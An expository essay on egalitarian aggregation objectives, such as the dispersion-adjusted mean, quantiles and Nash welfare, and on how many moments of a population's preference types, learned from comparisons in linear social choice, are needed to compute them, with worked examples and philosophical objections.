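# Egalitarian aggregation objectives and the preference data they need

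## Utilities, averages and three egalitarian objectives

An egalitarian aggregation objective is a rule for choosing one option for a whole group that takes into account how unequally the members benefit. The option may be a medical treatment that a health service will fund, or the answer that a chatbot gives to everybody who types the same question. Economists call rules for making group choices social welfare functions. The one they usually use, the utilitarian rule, picks the option with the highest average benefit. An egalitarian rule may pick an option with a somewhat lower average if it spreads the benefit more evenly. Philosophers and economists have long argued over these rules. More recently, researchers have studied what one has to know about a population to apply them, and how many questions it takes to find out. Much of that work comes from AI research, because developers train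 language models on the judgments of many people whose values differ.

A person's utility from an option is a number that increases with how good the option is for them. Averaging utilities requires the numbers to be comparable between people, so that a rise from 3 to 5 means as much for one person as for another. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, observe that economists have commonly assumed such comparability. The egalitarian rules also depend on where zero falls on each person's scale.

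Take a population of n people and let u₁, …, uₙ be their utilities from one particular option. Four summaries of these numbers recur throughout:

- The mean is μ = (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n.
- The standard deviation σ measures how far people typically lie from the mean. To get it, take each person's difference from μ, square it, average the squares and take the square root.
- The q-quantile is the lowest level v such that at least a share q of people have v or less. The 20th percentile is the 0.2-quantile.
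- The kth moment is the average of the kth powers, mₖ = (u₁ᵏ + … + uₙᵏ)/n. The first moment is the mean, and σ² = m₂ − m₁².

All four objectives keep the same value if two people swap utilities. Manski and Mullahy write that the planner usually cares about how utility is distributed in the population, not about who has which level.

The mean objective and its three egalitarian rivals are then:

- Mean: maximise μ.
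- Dispersion-adjusted mean: maximise μ − ασ, where α ≥ 0 sets the price of spread.
- Quantile: maximise the q-quantile of utility, for some low q.
- Expected concave utility: maximise (f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ))/n, where f rises ever more slowly, as the logarithm does.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, call the dispersion-adjusted mean "risk-adjusted welfare". The word "risk" comes from decision theory, and Manski and Mullahy explain why it carries over. An individual uncertain about the state of the world faces a distribution of utility over states, while a planner faces a distribution of utility over people. The arithmetic is the same, with aversion to inequality replacing aversion to risk. To express stronger aversion, a planner using a quantile objective chooses a lower q, and a planner using a concave f chooses a more sharply curved one. The limiting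 case of the quantile objective is the rule of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by its worst-off member. When f is the logarithm, the objective is called Nash welfare. It ranks options in the same order as the product of everyone's utilities and makes sense only if all utilities are positive.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares two responses with the same mean utility. The first gives everybody a utility of 2, and the second gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Nash welfare, the dispersion-adjusted mean (for any α above zero) and the 20th percentile are all higher for the first response.

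### Ten people and five options

The three objectives part ways once the means differ as well. Suppose that ten people must choose among five options.

| Option | Utilities | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 1 standard deviation | 20th percentile | Average logarithm | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten people 5 | 5.0 | 0 | **5.0** | 5 | 1.61 | 5.00 |
| B | five people 3, five people 11 | **7.0** | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.75 | 5.74 |
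| C | one person 1, nine people 7 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 | **7** | 1.75 | 5.76 |
| D | nine people 5, one person 10 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5 | 1.68 | 5.36 |
| E | five people 4, five people 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 | **1.79** | **6.00** |

B has the highest mean. Everyone under B is 4 away from the average of 7, so the standard deviation is 4. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives B the lowest score and A the highest. C has the highest 20th percentile. Only one person in ten is at 1 under C, so the lowest level that covers at least a fifth of the group is 7. E has the highest average logarithm. The last column converts this average back into units of utility as the geometric mean, which for E is the square root of 4 × 9, or 6.

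Option D wins under none of the four objectives. It is included to show that raising one person's utility from 5 to 10, with everyone else's the same as in A, lowers the dispersion-adjusted mean from 5 to 4.

These selections depend on each rule's settings. The dispersion-adjusted mean selects B when α is below about 0.27, C when α is between about 0.27 and 0.78, and A when α is higher. In a group of ten, the quantile objective with q at 0.1 or lower is the same as the worst-off rule, so C ranks last and A and D tie for first. The square root, which is also concave but curves less than the logarithm, still selects B. Which option an egalitarian objective selects from this table therefore depends on the kind of objective and how strongly egalitarian it is.

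### Types, features and moments

With five options and ten people, one could list all fifty utilities, but a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses and may have millions of users. The linear model makes such cases manageable by describing an option as a vector φ of features and a person as a vector θ of weights on those features, called the person's type. The person's utility is the inner product θ·φ, which is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

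Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) named the study of group choice under this model "linear social choice" in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They justify the model by the way developers build reward models, the programs that learn to score responses as people would. A reward model turns a text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If the embedding stays fixed, the score is linear in it. However, developers often train the embedding together with the weights, and Halpern and colleagues regard the linear model as a special case that is convenient to analyse.

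The types usually have length 1, meaning that the squares of a person's weights sum to 1. Doubling all of someone's weights would change none of their preferences between options, so preference data leave the length open and the modeller has to fix it by convention. (The convention is not innocent, since it gives everybody the same overall strength of feeling.)

All five options fit this model with three features. Let one person care only about the first feature, four people only about the second and five only about the third. The types are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the options are

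A = (5, 5, 5), B = (3, 3, 11), C = (1, 7, 7), D = (10, 5, 5), E = (4, 4, 9).

With fewer features, the linear model can be restrictive. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest example, three options described by a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in ascending order and a negative weight in descending order, and no weight produces any of the other four rankings. If the feature is the length of an answer, the model cannot represent a person who likes a medium length best. Adding the square of the length as a second feature makes all six rankings possible.

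What makes the model so useful here is the way it handles moments. The first moment of the types, M₁, is the average type. The second, M₂, is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the population average of the product θᵢθⱼ. In general Mₖ is a tensor, an array with k indices, whose entries are the averages of products of k weights. Now raise one person's utility to the kth power and multiply out the brackets. Each term is a product of k weights times the matching product of k features. Averaging over people affects only the weights, because the features are the same for everyone. Hence

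mₖ(φ) = ⟨Mₖ, φ ⊗ … ⊗ φ⟩, with k copies of φ.

The right-hand side, a contraction, is an instruction to multiply every entry of Mₖ by the matching product of features and add the results.

In the example M₁ = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), so the mean utility of B is 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 11 = 7. M₂ has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since nobody in this group puts weight on more than one feature. The second moment of B is 0.1 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.5 × 121 = 65. Subtracting 7² gives a variance of 16, so the standard deviation is 4, as in the table. M₁ and M₂ depend only on the people, so anyone who has learned them can compute the mean and standard deviation of any option from its features, including a new one.

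### Comparisons

Nobody observes θ directly. The usual evidence is a comparison, in which one person says which of two options they prefer. In the linear model, a person of type θ prefers φ to φ′ when θ·(φ − φ′) is positive, so their answer depends only on the difference between the two feature vectors. The answer is one bit and doesn't show how strong the preference is. For example, five people choose A over B and five choose B over A, although moving from A to B would lower the utility of each of the first five by 2 and raise that of each of the others by 6.

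All the objectives use amounts of utility, which people could be asked to rate directly. The case for asking them to compare answers instead is that people may use rating scales differently, so that one person's 3 out of 5 is another's 4. Halpern and colleagues give a more general reason for learning from human judgments, which is that people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to specify one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This argument supports ratings as much as comparisons.

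Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, scored 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of them. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. There were far more comparisons than scores, but agreement was still higher for the comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Differences in how people use the scale are worse than ordinary noise for an egalitarian objective, because they would look like differences in how well off people are. But the comparisons gave only an ordering in arbitrary units, and the researchers needed the scores that the experts agreed on to fix a common scale.

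According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), ratings can also be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are better for ordering the close contenders. Lambert reports that language-model developers nevertheless commonly train on comparisons. Some developers ask how strongly a person prefers one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but reduce the answer to a single bit before training.

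Economists also use similar data. A real choice, such as a purchase, shows only that the person liked the chosen option at least as much as the others available, and Manski and Mullahy doubt that records of such choices can reveal a whole population's preferences without unrealistic assumptions. They are more hopeful about surveys of hypothetical choices, which health economists already use to value states of health. Surveys can at least include pairs of options that never occur in real life.

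### Disagreement and spread

The three objectives penalise spread, which is the inequality in the utilities people get from a single option. A set of comparisons shows directly how far people disagree in ranking several options, but this disagreement does not measure spread.

In the three-feature version of the table, one person likes D best, four like C best and five like B best. The group is divided over its first choice, yet A has no spread. Conversely, if we add a sixth option that gives everyone 2, all ten people prefer B to it, yet B still has a standard deviation of 4.

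*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* gives an extreme example of this. Half of the population has types close to some vector θ and the other half has types close to −θ, so the two camps have opposite preferences. Every option then has a mean utility of about zero. An option with features φ = βθ gives one camp a utility of β and the other −β, so its standard deviation is β. An option whose features are orthogonal to θ gives everybody a utility of roughly zero, so its standard deviation is also close to zero. The mean objective ranks the two options equally, whereas the dispersion-adjusted mean ranks the second higher for any positive α, even though the camps' preferences are still just as opposed.

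## Why knowing the average is not enough

A planner who knows only an option's mean utility cannot calculate any of the three egalitarian objectives. For example, two people with utilities of 5 and 5 have the same mean as two people with utilities of 1 and 9. But the standard deviation is 0 for the equal pair and 4 for the unequal pair, the 20th percentile is 5 for the equal pair and 1 for the unequal pair, and the average logarithm is 1.61 for the equal pair and 1.10 for the unequal pair (equivalent to geometric means of 5 and 3).

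Other concave functions have the same problem as the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave f(u) is never more than f of the average, and inequality between people usually makes it less. The only functions that escape are straight lines. To see why, let a share p of a population have utility a and everyone else utility b, and compare it with a population in which everybody has pa + (1 − p)b. The means are equal. If the mean alone determined the average of f, then

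p·f(a) + (1 − p)·f(b) = f(pa + (1 − p)b).

As p runs from 0 to 1, the left side traces the straight line between two points on the graph of f, and the right side traces the graph itself. The two sides are equal for every a and b only if f is a straight line, and maximising the average of a rising straight line is equivalent to maximising the mean.

If the planner knows the range of utilities, the mean still limits how low the geometric mean can be. When everyone is between 1 and 9 and the mean is 5, the unequal pair of 1 and 9 gives the lowest possible geometric mean, which is 3. That option therefore does at least as well on this objective as any option with a mean of 3 or less. More detailed knowledge matters when the means are closer together than that.

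### One average type for all options

In the linear model, the average of θ·φ is M₁·φ, where M₁ is the average type, so the planner doesn't need to learn each option's mean utility separately. Ge and colleagues observe that with d features, the d numbers in M₁ are enough to maximise mean utility over an unlimited number of options.

This shortcut depends on utility being linear in the weights. Suppose three people must agree on the length of a document, and each loses one point for every page by which it misses their ideal. If all three want 4 pages, a 4-page document is best. If their ideals are 1, 1 and 10 pages, the average ideal is still 4, but a 4-page document loses them 4 points on average and a 1-page document only 3. The shortcut would work with a squared loss. For a person with ideal t, −(x − t)² equals −x² + 2tx − t². The last term is the same for all lengths x, and the rest is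 linear in the features x and x², with weights 2t and −1. The shortcut can therefore work even when utility is not linear in the length of the document.

When all types have length 1, the average type contains some information about disagreement. Each person's squared weights sum to 1, so the variances of the d weights sum to 1 minus the squared length of M₁. For the ten people in the earlier example, M₁ = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and the total variance is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. But M₁ doesn't show how this total is divided among the features, or which options would give people widely different utilities.

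### The ladder of moments

Adding the second moment fills this gap, but populations can still differ in higher moments. Ge and colleagues prove that for every k there are two populations with the same first k moments and different (k+1)st moments. With two features, a type of length 1 is a pair of weights (cos t, sin t), which is a point on a circle. One population can be spread around the circle with density proportional to 1 + ε·cos((k+1)t) and the other with density proportional to 1 − ε·cos((k+1)t), where ε is between 0 and 1. The first k moments are averages of products of at most k weights, and each such product is a sum of waves that go through at most k cycles around the circle. Multiplying any of these waves by cos((k+1)t) gives an average of zero, so the two populations have the same first k moments. Some products of k+1 weights contain a wave with the same frequency as cos((k+1)t),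 which does not cancel, so the (k+1)st moments differ.

For k = 1, the "plus" population has its peaks at 0° and 180°, and the "minus" population at 90° and 270°. Both have an average type of zero, so every option has a mean utility of zero. Since cos²t = (1 + cos 2t)/2, however, the option (1, 0) has a variance of ½ + ε/4 in the plus population and ½ − ε/4 in the minus population. With ε = 1 these are ¾ and ¼, and for the option (0, 1) they are the other way round. A planner who penalises the standard deviation should choose (0, 1) for the plus population and (1, 0) for the minus population, and M₁ gives no hint of which one is in front of them. (One comparison per person gives no hint either, since every question splits both populations in half.)

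For k = 2 there are three peaks, at 0°, 120° and 240° in the plus population and at 60°, 180° and 300° in the minus population. Shrinking each peak to a point that holds a third of the people simplifies the arithmetic and keeps the first two moments equal across the populations. The option (1, 0) then gives the three plus groups utilities of 1, −½ and −½, and the three minus groups −1, ½ and ½. Both populations have a mean of 0 and a variance of ½, and the same is true for any other option of length 1. The dispersion-adjusted mean is therefore the same for both populations and can be computed without telling them apart. But the 20th percentile of (1, 0) is −½ in the plus population and −1 in the minus population. The average logarithm also differs. If 3 is added to every utility so that the logarithms exist, the geometric mean is 2.92 in the plus population and 2.90 in the minus population.

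With more than two features, adding the same ripple in two of the weights to a uniform distribution over the sphere gives such a pair for every k.

Small groups can also agree a long way up the ladder. The following two options for six people have the same first five moments.

| | Option P | Option Q |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 1, 6, 7, 17, 18, 23 | 2, 3, 11, 13, 21, 22 |
| Mean | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 7.79 | 7.79 |
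| Lowest utility | 1 | **2** |
| 20th percentile | **6** | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 8.16 | **8.57** |

Someone who knew all five moments exactly could not tell which option had the higher 20th percentile or the higher geometric mean, and in this case the answers are different.

### What each objective needs

The straight-line argument extends to higher moments. The first k moments determine the average of a continuous f for every population only if f is a polynomial of degree k or less. For k = 2, compare four people with utilities 0, 2, 2, 2 and four with 1, 1, 1, 3. Both groups have a mean of 1.5 and a second moment of 3. If these two numbers determined the average of f, then f(0) + 3f(2) would equal 3f(1) + f(3), and the same would hold for any other starting point and spacing. Straight lines and quadratics are the only continuous functions that satisfy this condition. The multipliers 1,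 3, 3, 1 are binomial coefficients, and the next row, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, gives the corresponding condition for three moments. The row above, 1, 2, 1, compares two people at the extremes with two in the middle, as in the opening example.

Economists know the quadratic case from finance, where the standard theory of portfolios ranks investments by mean and standard deviation. According to *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013), the view that such a ranking implies a quadratic utility function goes back to Harry Markowitz, who devised the theory in the 1950s. If u has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of 2au − u² is 2aμ − (μ² + σ²). But 2au − u² falls once u passes a, so it would be a sensible egalitarian objective only if nobody's utility could exceed a.

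The dispersion-adjusted mean also needs only two moments, because σ² = m₂ − m₁², although it is not the average of any f. Nash welfare depends on the logarithm, which is not a polynomial, and Ge and colleagues note that no finite set of moments gives it exactly. No finite set of moments gives a quantile either.

How much this matters in practice depends on the utilities. *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, a paper on choosing between investment projects, reports that distributions with the same moments can have extremely different certainty equivalents for functions whose derivatives alternate in sign, such as the logarithm. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount exactly as good as the distribution, which for the logarithm is the geometric mean. In the three-peak example, the gap was only 0.02 because nobody's utility was near zero, where the logarithm falls steeply. Polynomials approximate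 the logarithm well when utilities stay away from zero.

The number of values to learn also grows quickly with k. M₂ has d² entries, but only d(d+1)/2 of them are distinct because θᵢθⱼ = θⱼθᵢ. M₃ has d(d+1)(d+2)/6 distinct entries, and the moments up to the kth have (d+k)!/(d!·k!) − 1 in total. The table gives these counts for 3 features and for 1,000, which is a modest size for a text embedding.

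| Objective | Moments needed for the exact value | Distinct numbers, d = 3 | Distinct numbers, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | M₁ | 3 | 1,000 |
| Dispersion-adjusted mean | M₁, M₂ | 9 | 501,500 |
| Average of a cubic | M₁, M₂, M₃ | 19 | 167,668,500 |
| Average of a polynomial of degree k | M₁, …, Mₖ | (3+k)!/(3!·k!) − 1 | (1,000+k)!/(1,000!·k!) − 1 |
| Average logarithm | no finite number is enough | – | – |
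| Quantile | no finite number is enough | – | – |

If every type has length 1, the counts are slightly lower, because the diagonal of M₂ must then sum to 1. The counts are for a planner who wants to be able to evaluate any option. For one particular option, the first k moments of its utilities are enough.

### How close k moments come

All the moments of a population of types together determine it, but no finite number of them does. Knowing every moment means knowing the average of every polynomial in the weights. On a bounded space such as the sphere, polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like at every point at once, so the moments also determine the average of every continuous function. No two different distributions share all of these averages. The result can fail on an unbounded space. For example, the lognormal distribution, a common model of incomes, has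 no upper limit, and other distributions share all its moments.

Ge and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how closely a finite number of moments determines a population. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that people would have to move, from type to type, to turn one population into the other. If two populations on the sphere have the same first k moments, this distance is at most C·d/k, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on d, k or the populations.

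The proof uses the fact that this distance equals the largest possible difference between a function's averages in the two populations, among functions whose slope never exceeds 1. Any such function is within about d/k of some polynomial of degree k. The polynomial has the same average in both populations because their first k moments match, so only the approximation error can contribute to the difference.

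This guarantee is weak when there are many features. No two types are more than 2 apart, so the bound is informative only once k exceeds C·d/2, and by then the number of distinct entries is enormous. The factor d disappears, however, for an objective that looks at one option at a time. If φ has length at most 1, its utilities lie between −1 and 1, and the first k moments of the types determine the first k moments of those utilities. *Spectrum Estimation from Samples* (Kong and Valiant, 2016) shows that distributions on [−1, 1] that share k moments are within a constant times 1/k of each other in Wasserstein distance. The average of f(u) can then differ by at most that distance times the steepest slope of f. The bound with the factor d is still useful for objectives that involve several options at once, such as choosing a set of responses from which each person takes their favourite. A small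 Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that a quantile will be similar, because moving a few people a long way can change it a great deal.

The rate 1/k is the best possible in general. Kong and Valiant also proved a lower bound, and *Moments, Random Walks, and Limits for Spectrum Approximation* (2023) tightened it by a factor of about four, showing that some pairs of distributions on [−1, 1] share their first k moments and are still 2/(k+1) apart. The three-peak populations are an example with k = 2. Turning utilities of −½, −½ and 1 into −1, ½ and ½ takes moves of ½, 1 and ½, which average 2/3.

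These bounds assume that the planner knows the matching moments exactly. According to *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024), getting within about 1/k of the true distribution requires estimating the ordinary moments to an accuracy of about 1/2ᵏ. For example, suppose the circle has twenty equally spaced groups instead of three. Rotating all the groups by half a step leaves the first nineteen moments of the utilities from (1, 0) unchanged and changes the twentieth by about four millionths, yet the distributions of utility before and after the rotation are 0.1 apart.

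## The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

In the notation of the linear model, the dispersion-adjusted mean that Ge and colleagues define is

M₁·φ − α√(φᵀM₂φ − (M₁·φ)²).

The term φᵀM₂φ is the second moment of people's utilities from φ, so the square root is their standard deviation.

Suppose half of a population has type (1, 0) and the other half has type (0.6, 0.8). Then M₁ = (0.8, 0.4), and M₂ has 0.68 and 0.32 on its diagonal and 0.24 off the diagonal. For the option (10, 0), the mean is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the second moment is 0.68 × 100 = 68. The variance is 68 − 64 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2 and the score is 8 − 2α. For (6, 8), the mean is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8 and the second moment is 24.48 + 23.04 + 20.48 = 68, so the score is the same. The first half gets 10 from (10, 0) and 6 from (6, 8), while the second half gets 6 from (10, 0) and 10 from (6, 8).

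If the options are two ways of spending a town's budget, the town can also spend half the money on each. The blend (8, 4) gives everybody 8, so it has no spread and scores 8 whatever α is. A blend never scores less than the weighted average of its options' scores. Its mean is the weighted average of their means, and its standard deviation is at most the weighted average of theirs, because each person's deviations from the mean under the different options can cancel when blended but can't add up to more than their weighted total.

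The score is concave in φ, which makes it easy to maximise over a convex set, meaning one that contains every blend of its members. An algorithm that improves the score in small steps cannot get stuck on a lower peak, because every local maximum is also a global maximum. The possible divisions of a budget form a convex set, but a list of chatbot answers does not, because the midpoint between two answers' embeddings may not correspond to any text. The planner therefore has to score the answers one by one.

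### Where the idea comes from

Portfolio theory started from the benefit of blending. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule of maximising expected return because it never ranks a diversified portfolio above every undiversified one. He proposed instead that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, without combining the two into a score. The investor discards any portfolio if another is better on one count and no worse on the other, then chooses among the remaining "efficient" portfolios according to taste.

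The same filter discards none of the options in the ten-person table, because the mean and the standard deviation both rise in the order A, D, C, E, B. To choose a single option, a planner has to decide how much of the mean to give up for a smaller standard deviation.

The ranking can also depend on whether the planner penalizes the standard deviation or the variance. The standard deviation is in the same units as utility, so multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number never changes the ranking. The variance is in squared units, so the same rescaling can change the ranking. If the planner subtracts the variance from the mean with a coefficient of 1, A has the highest score in the table, but if we first divide all the utilities by ten, C does. Since the units of utility are arbitrary, the planner must adjust the coefficient on the variance whenever they change.

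The philosopher Nicholas Rescher used an "effective average" in *Distributive Justice* (1966). In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), Rawls cites Rescher for the view that society should maximise average utility minus some fraction or multiple of the standard deviation. Rawls treats this view as a rival to his own worst-off rule, the difference principle. He assumes that both apply only once everyone has equal basic liberties, so neither could justify trading those liberties for a higher average. Rescher also wanted a minimum level of utility for everyone, and Rawls notes that a planner can combine such a floor with the penalty on spread.

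Designers of group recommender systems, which pick a film or a restaurant for several people at once, were using a similar objective by 2009. They subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average of the members' predicted ratings. The penalty was the variance of the ratings in one version and the average difference between pairs of members' ratings in another.

### Spread across people, objectives and estimates

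Work on training language models for people with different preferences often still uses the plain mean. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), for example, lets the reward for a response vary by user type and maximises the expected reward across types, calling this a natural choice.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) measures spread across people. It has several AI agents allocate medical resources among eight patients and scores each allocation in several ways. One score adds up how far the patients' needs are met, weighted by each patient's chance of survival or recovery with adequate resources. Another is how far needs are met for the patient who fares worst on that measure, and a third is the variance across the eight patients. The paper uses the variance to evaluate allocations. Variance would be a poor target on its own, because an allocation that gives nobody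 anything has zero variance. The dispersion-adjusted mean avoids this problem by also including the average.

Other recent systems penalise variance across something other than people. *RVPO* (2026), from Apple, trains a model on several reward objectives at once and penalises variance across the objectives, so that the model doesn't neglect one requirement while doing well on the rest. A response could satisfy all the objectives equally and still please only half of its readers. But the formula is similar enough that one of the experiments is relevant here. The researchers trained a model on medical questions with a range of penalty coefficients, and its performance went up and down as the coefficient increased. Each setting had only one training run, so some of this may be noise, but it suggests that the coefficient needs careful tuning.

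A reward model's uncertainty about its own estimates is another kind of spread. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) treats a reward model's scores as noisy estimates of how good a response is. During training, its method keeps the language model closer to its original behaviour on responses whose reward is more uncertain. Suppose everyone gets a utility of 5 from a response, but the reward model has seen few responses like it. The uncertainty is large and the spread across people is zero. If instead half the people get 3 and half get 11, and the reward model has learned this precisely, the uncertainty is small and the spread across people is large. Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty but doesn't make people's utilities more equal.

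### The price of spread

Rawls asks how to choose the multiple of the standard deviation, and how it should change as the average changes. He calls the objective intuitionist, meaning that it combines several principles and leaves their relative weights to judgment. Two planners who accept the formula can still disagree about most actual choices. In the ten-person table, for example, the chosen option changes from B to C to A as α rises.

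Rawls regards a theory that leaves the weights open as only half a conception of justice, though he doesn't think it is irrational and allows that there may be no way to avoid weighing principles by intuition. He also suspects that people who balance average welfare against equality may be following the difference principle without realising it. One alternative to choosing the multiple α by intuition is to derive it from a percentile of the population that the planner wants to protect, although somebody then has to choose the percentile.

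With a fixed α, the increase in average utility needed to offset a one-unit rise in standard deviation is always the same, however well off or unequal the group already is. Rawls expects most people to weigh equality differently. In his diagram of the trade-off, as equality declines, each further decline takes a larger increase in total satisfaction to offset. He also thinks we would find it more urgent to increase equality when a large total is unequally distributed than when it is already distributed fairly evenly.

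The rule can become circular if the weight on inequality depends on how well off people are. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) gives the example of a hospital with one ventilator. The hospital's planner is a utilitarian in a crisis, when total welfare is below some threshold, and otherwise gives absolute priority to the worst-off. If she allocates the ventilator as a utilitarian, total welfare ends up above the threshold, so she should have put the worst-off first. If she puts the worst-off first, total welfare ends up below the threshold, so she should have acted as a utilitarian.

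The same thing can happen with α. Suppose α is 0 if the chosen option has a mean below 6 and 1 otherwise. If α = 0, the planner chooses B, but B's mean of 7 requires α = 1. If α = 1, she chooses A, but A's mean of 5 requires α = 0. So no choice from the table is consistent with the rule.

The criteria in the ventilator paper are worst-case weighted averages of two people's utilities. The planner considers a set of possible weights and uses those that give the lowest average. She is a utilitarian if the set contains only equal weights, and looks only at the worse-off person if it contains every division of the weight between the two. The dispersion-adjusted mean for two people lies between these extremes when α is between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is half the gap between their utilities, so the score gives the worse-off person a weight of (1 + α)/2 and the better-off person a weight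 of (1 − α)/2. At α = 1 the better-off person no longer counts. Above 1 their weight is negative, so the score falls when they gain.

### When a gain lowers the score

In larger groups, this happens at a much lower α. At α = 1, option D scores 4 and option A scores 5, although D differs from A only in giving one person 10 instead of 5. This violates the Pareto principle that one option is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

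To find out when a gain lowers the score, let person i be z standard deviations above the mean, so that z = (uᵢ − μ)/σ, and raise their utility by a small amount t. The mean rises by t/n. The variance rises by about 2t(uᵢ − μ)/n, and hence the standard deviation by about tz/n. The score therefore changes by about

t(1 − αz)/n,

which is negative if z is greater than 1/α. At α = 1, a small gain lowers the score if it goes to anyone more than one standard deviation above the mean. At α = 0.5, the person has to be more than two standard deviations above it.

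In a group of n people, nobody can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. Measured in standard deviations, everybody's squared distances from the mean add up to n. If one person is z above the mean, the other n − 1 people must together be z below it, and their squared distances add up to at least z²/(n − 1), the total when they share the shortfall equally. So z² + z²/(n − 1) can be at most n, which means that z can be at most √(n − 1). A gain can therefore never lower the score if α is at most 1/√(n − 1). If α is higher, giving something extra to one person when everyone is equal lowers the score.

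For ten people the limit is 1/3, and at that value A and D tie. A planner for this group could choose α = 0.3, which selects C instead of B and never penalises a gain. But for a million people the limit is about 0.001, and a penalty that small will rarely change a decision.

Large populations raise a more serious worry than a single lucky person. Suppose a health service serves everyone equally well and can add a treatment that benefits a share p of its patients by t and costs nobody anything. The mean rises by pt, and the standard deviation goes from 0 to t√(p(1 − p)). The score falls if

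p < α²/(1 + α²).

At α = 1, the service would refuse any free benefit that went to fewer than half of its patients, and at α = 0.5, any that went to fewer than a fifth. It would accept a free treatment for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred only if α were at most about 0.1. An investor who maximized the mean minus one standard deviation would turn down a free lottery ticket for the same reason.

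### Levelling down

Conversely, taking 5 away from the best-off person in D and giving it to no one raises the score from 4 to 5. Philosophers call such a change levelling down, and in the 1990s Derek Parfit made it the basis of a well-known objection to egalitarianism. He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that destroys the advantages of the better-off and helps nobody is in one respect an improvement, a conclusion many people find absurd.

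Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends egalitarianism, accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is. But he doesn't think anybody should blind the sighted, because equality isn't the only thing that matters. He also questions the objection's assumption that one outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He argues that it would be bad if the wicked fared better than the saintly, even if this was worse for nobody.

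These replies are less useful to a defender of the dispersion-adjusted mean. Temkin can say that A is more equal than D and still worse overall. At α = 1, the dispersion-adjusted mean ranks A above D overall, so its defender would have to argue that the extra equality was worth the tenth person's loss. Saying that the other nine resent the tenth person's luck wouldn't help, because any resentment should already have lowered their utilities under D, and these are still 5 in the table.

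Describing options only by their average and their equality makes the problem easy to miss. Rawls's diagram plots total satisfaction against equality, and one arrangement is clearly better than another only if it is better on both. D has the higher total and A is more equal, so the choice between them looks like a trade-off. The diagram doesn't show that nobody is better off under A.

Parfit's alternative was to give benefits more weight the worse off their recipients are, without valuing equality in itself. This leads to averaging a concave function of utility. There are also ways to repair the dispersion-adjusted mean while keeping its basic form.

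### Repairs that never punish a gain

The standard deviation treats people above the mean in the same way as people below it. Under C, one person has 1 and nine have 7. In the mirror image of C about its mean, one person has 11.8 and nine have 5.8. Both have a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the dispersion-adjusted mean is the same for every α, although the worst-off person has 1 under C and 5.8 in its mirror image. Rawls writes that the objective shows more concern for the less favoured than the plain average does. That is true of many choices, but not of the choice between these two distributions, which both objectives rank equally.

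The lower semideviation measures only how far people fall below the mean. Each person's shortfall is their distance below the mean, or zero if they are at or above it. The lower semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall over the whole population. The repaired objective is the mean minus α times the lower semideviation, with α at most 1.

A gain for somebody at the top still has a side effect, because it raises the mean and so increases everyone else's shortfall. But the effect is never large enough to lower the score. Write dᵢ for person i's shortfall, d̄ for the average shortfall and s for the semideviation. If person i gains a small amount t, the score changes by about

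t(1 − α(d̄ − dᵢ)/s)/n.

An average of non-negative numbers is never more than the square root of the average of their squares, so d̄ is at most s. Since dᵢ is never negative, the whole expression can't be negative as long as α is at most 1. This limit on α doesn't shrink as the population grows.

The other repair uses the Gini coefficient, which is the most commonly used measure of inequality according to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank guide. It is the average gap between two people picked at random, where the same person can be picked twice, divided by twice the mean. Subramanian (2025) points out in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality* that the Gini coefficient takes account of the entire distribution, unlike newer indicators such as the share of income going to the top. The economist Amartya Sen proposed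 measuring welfare as the mean multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

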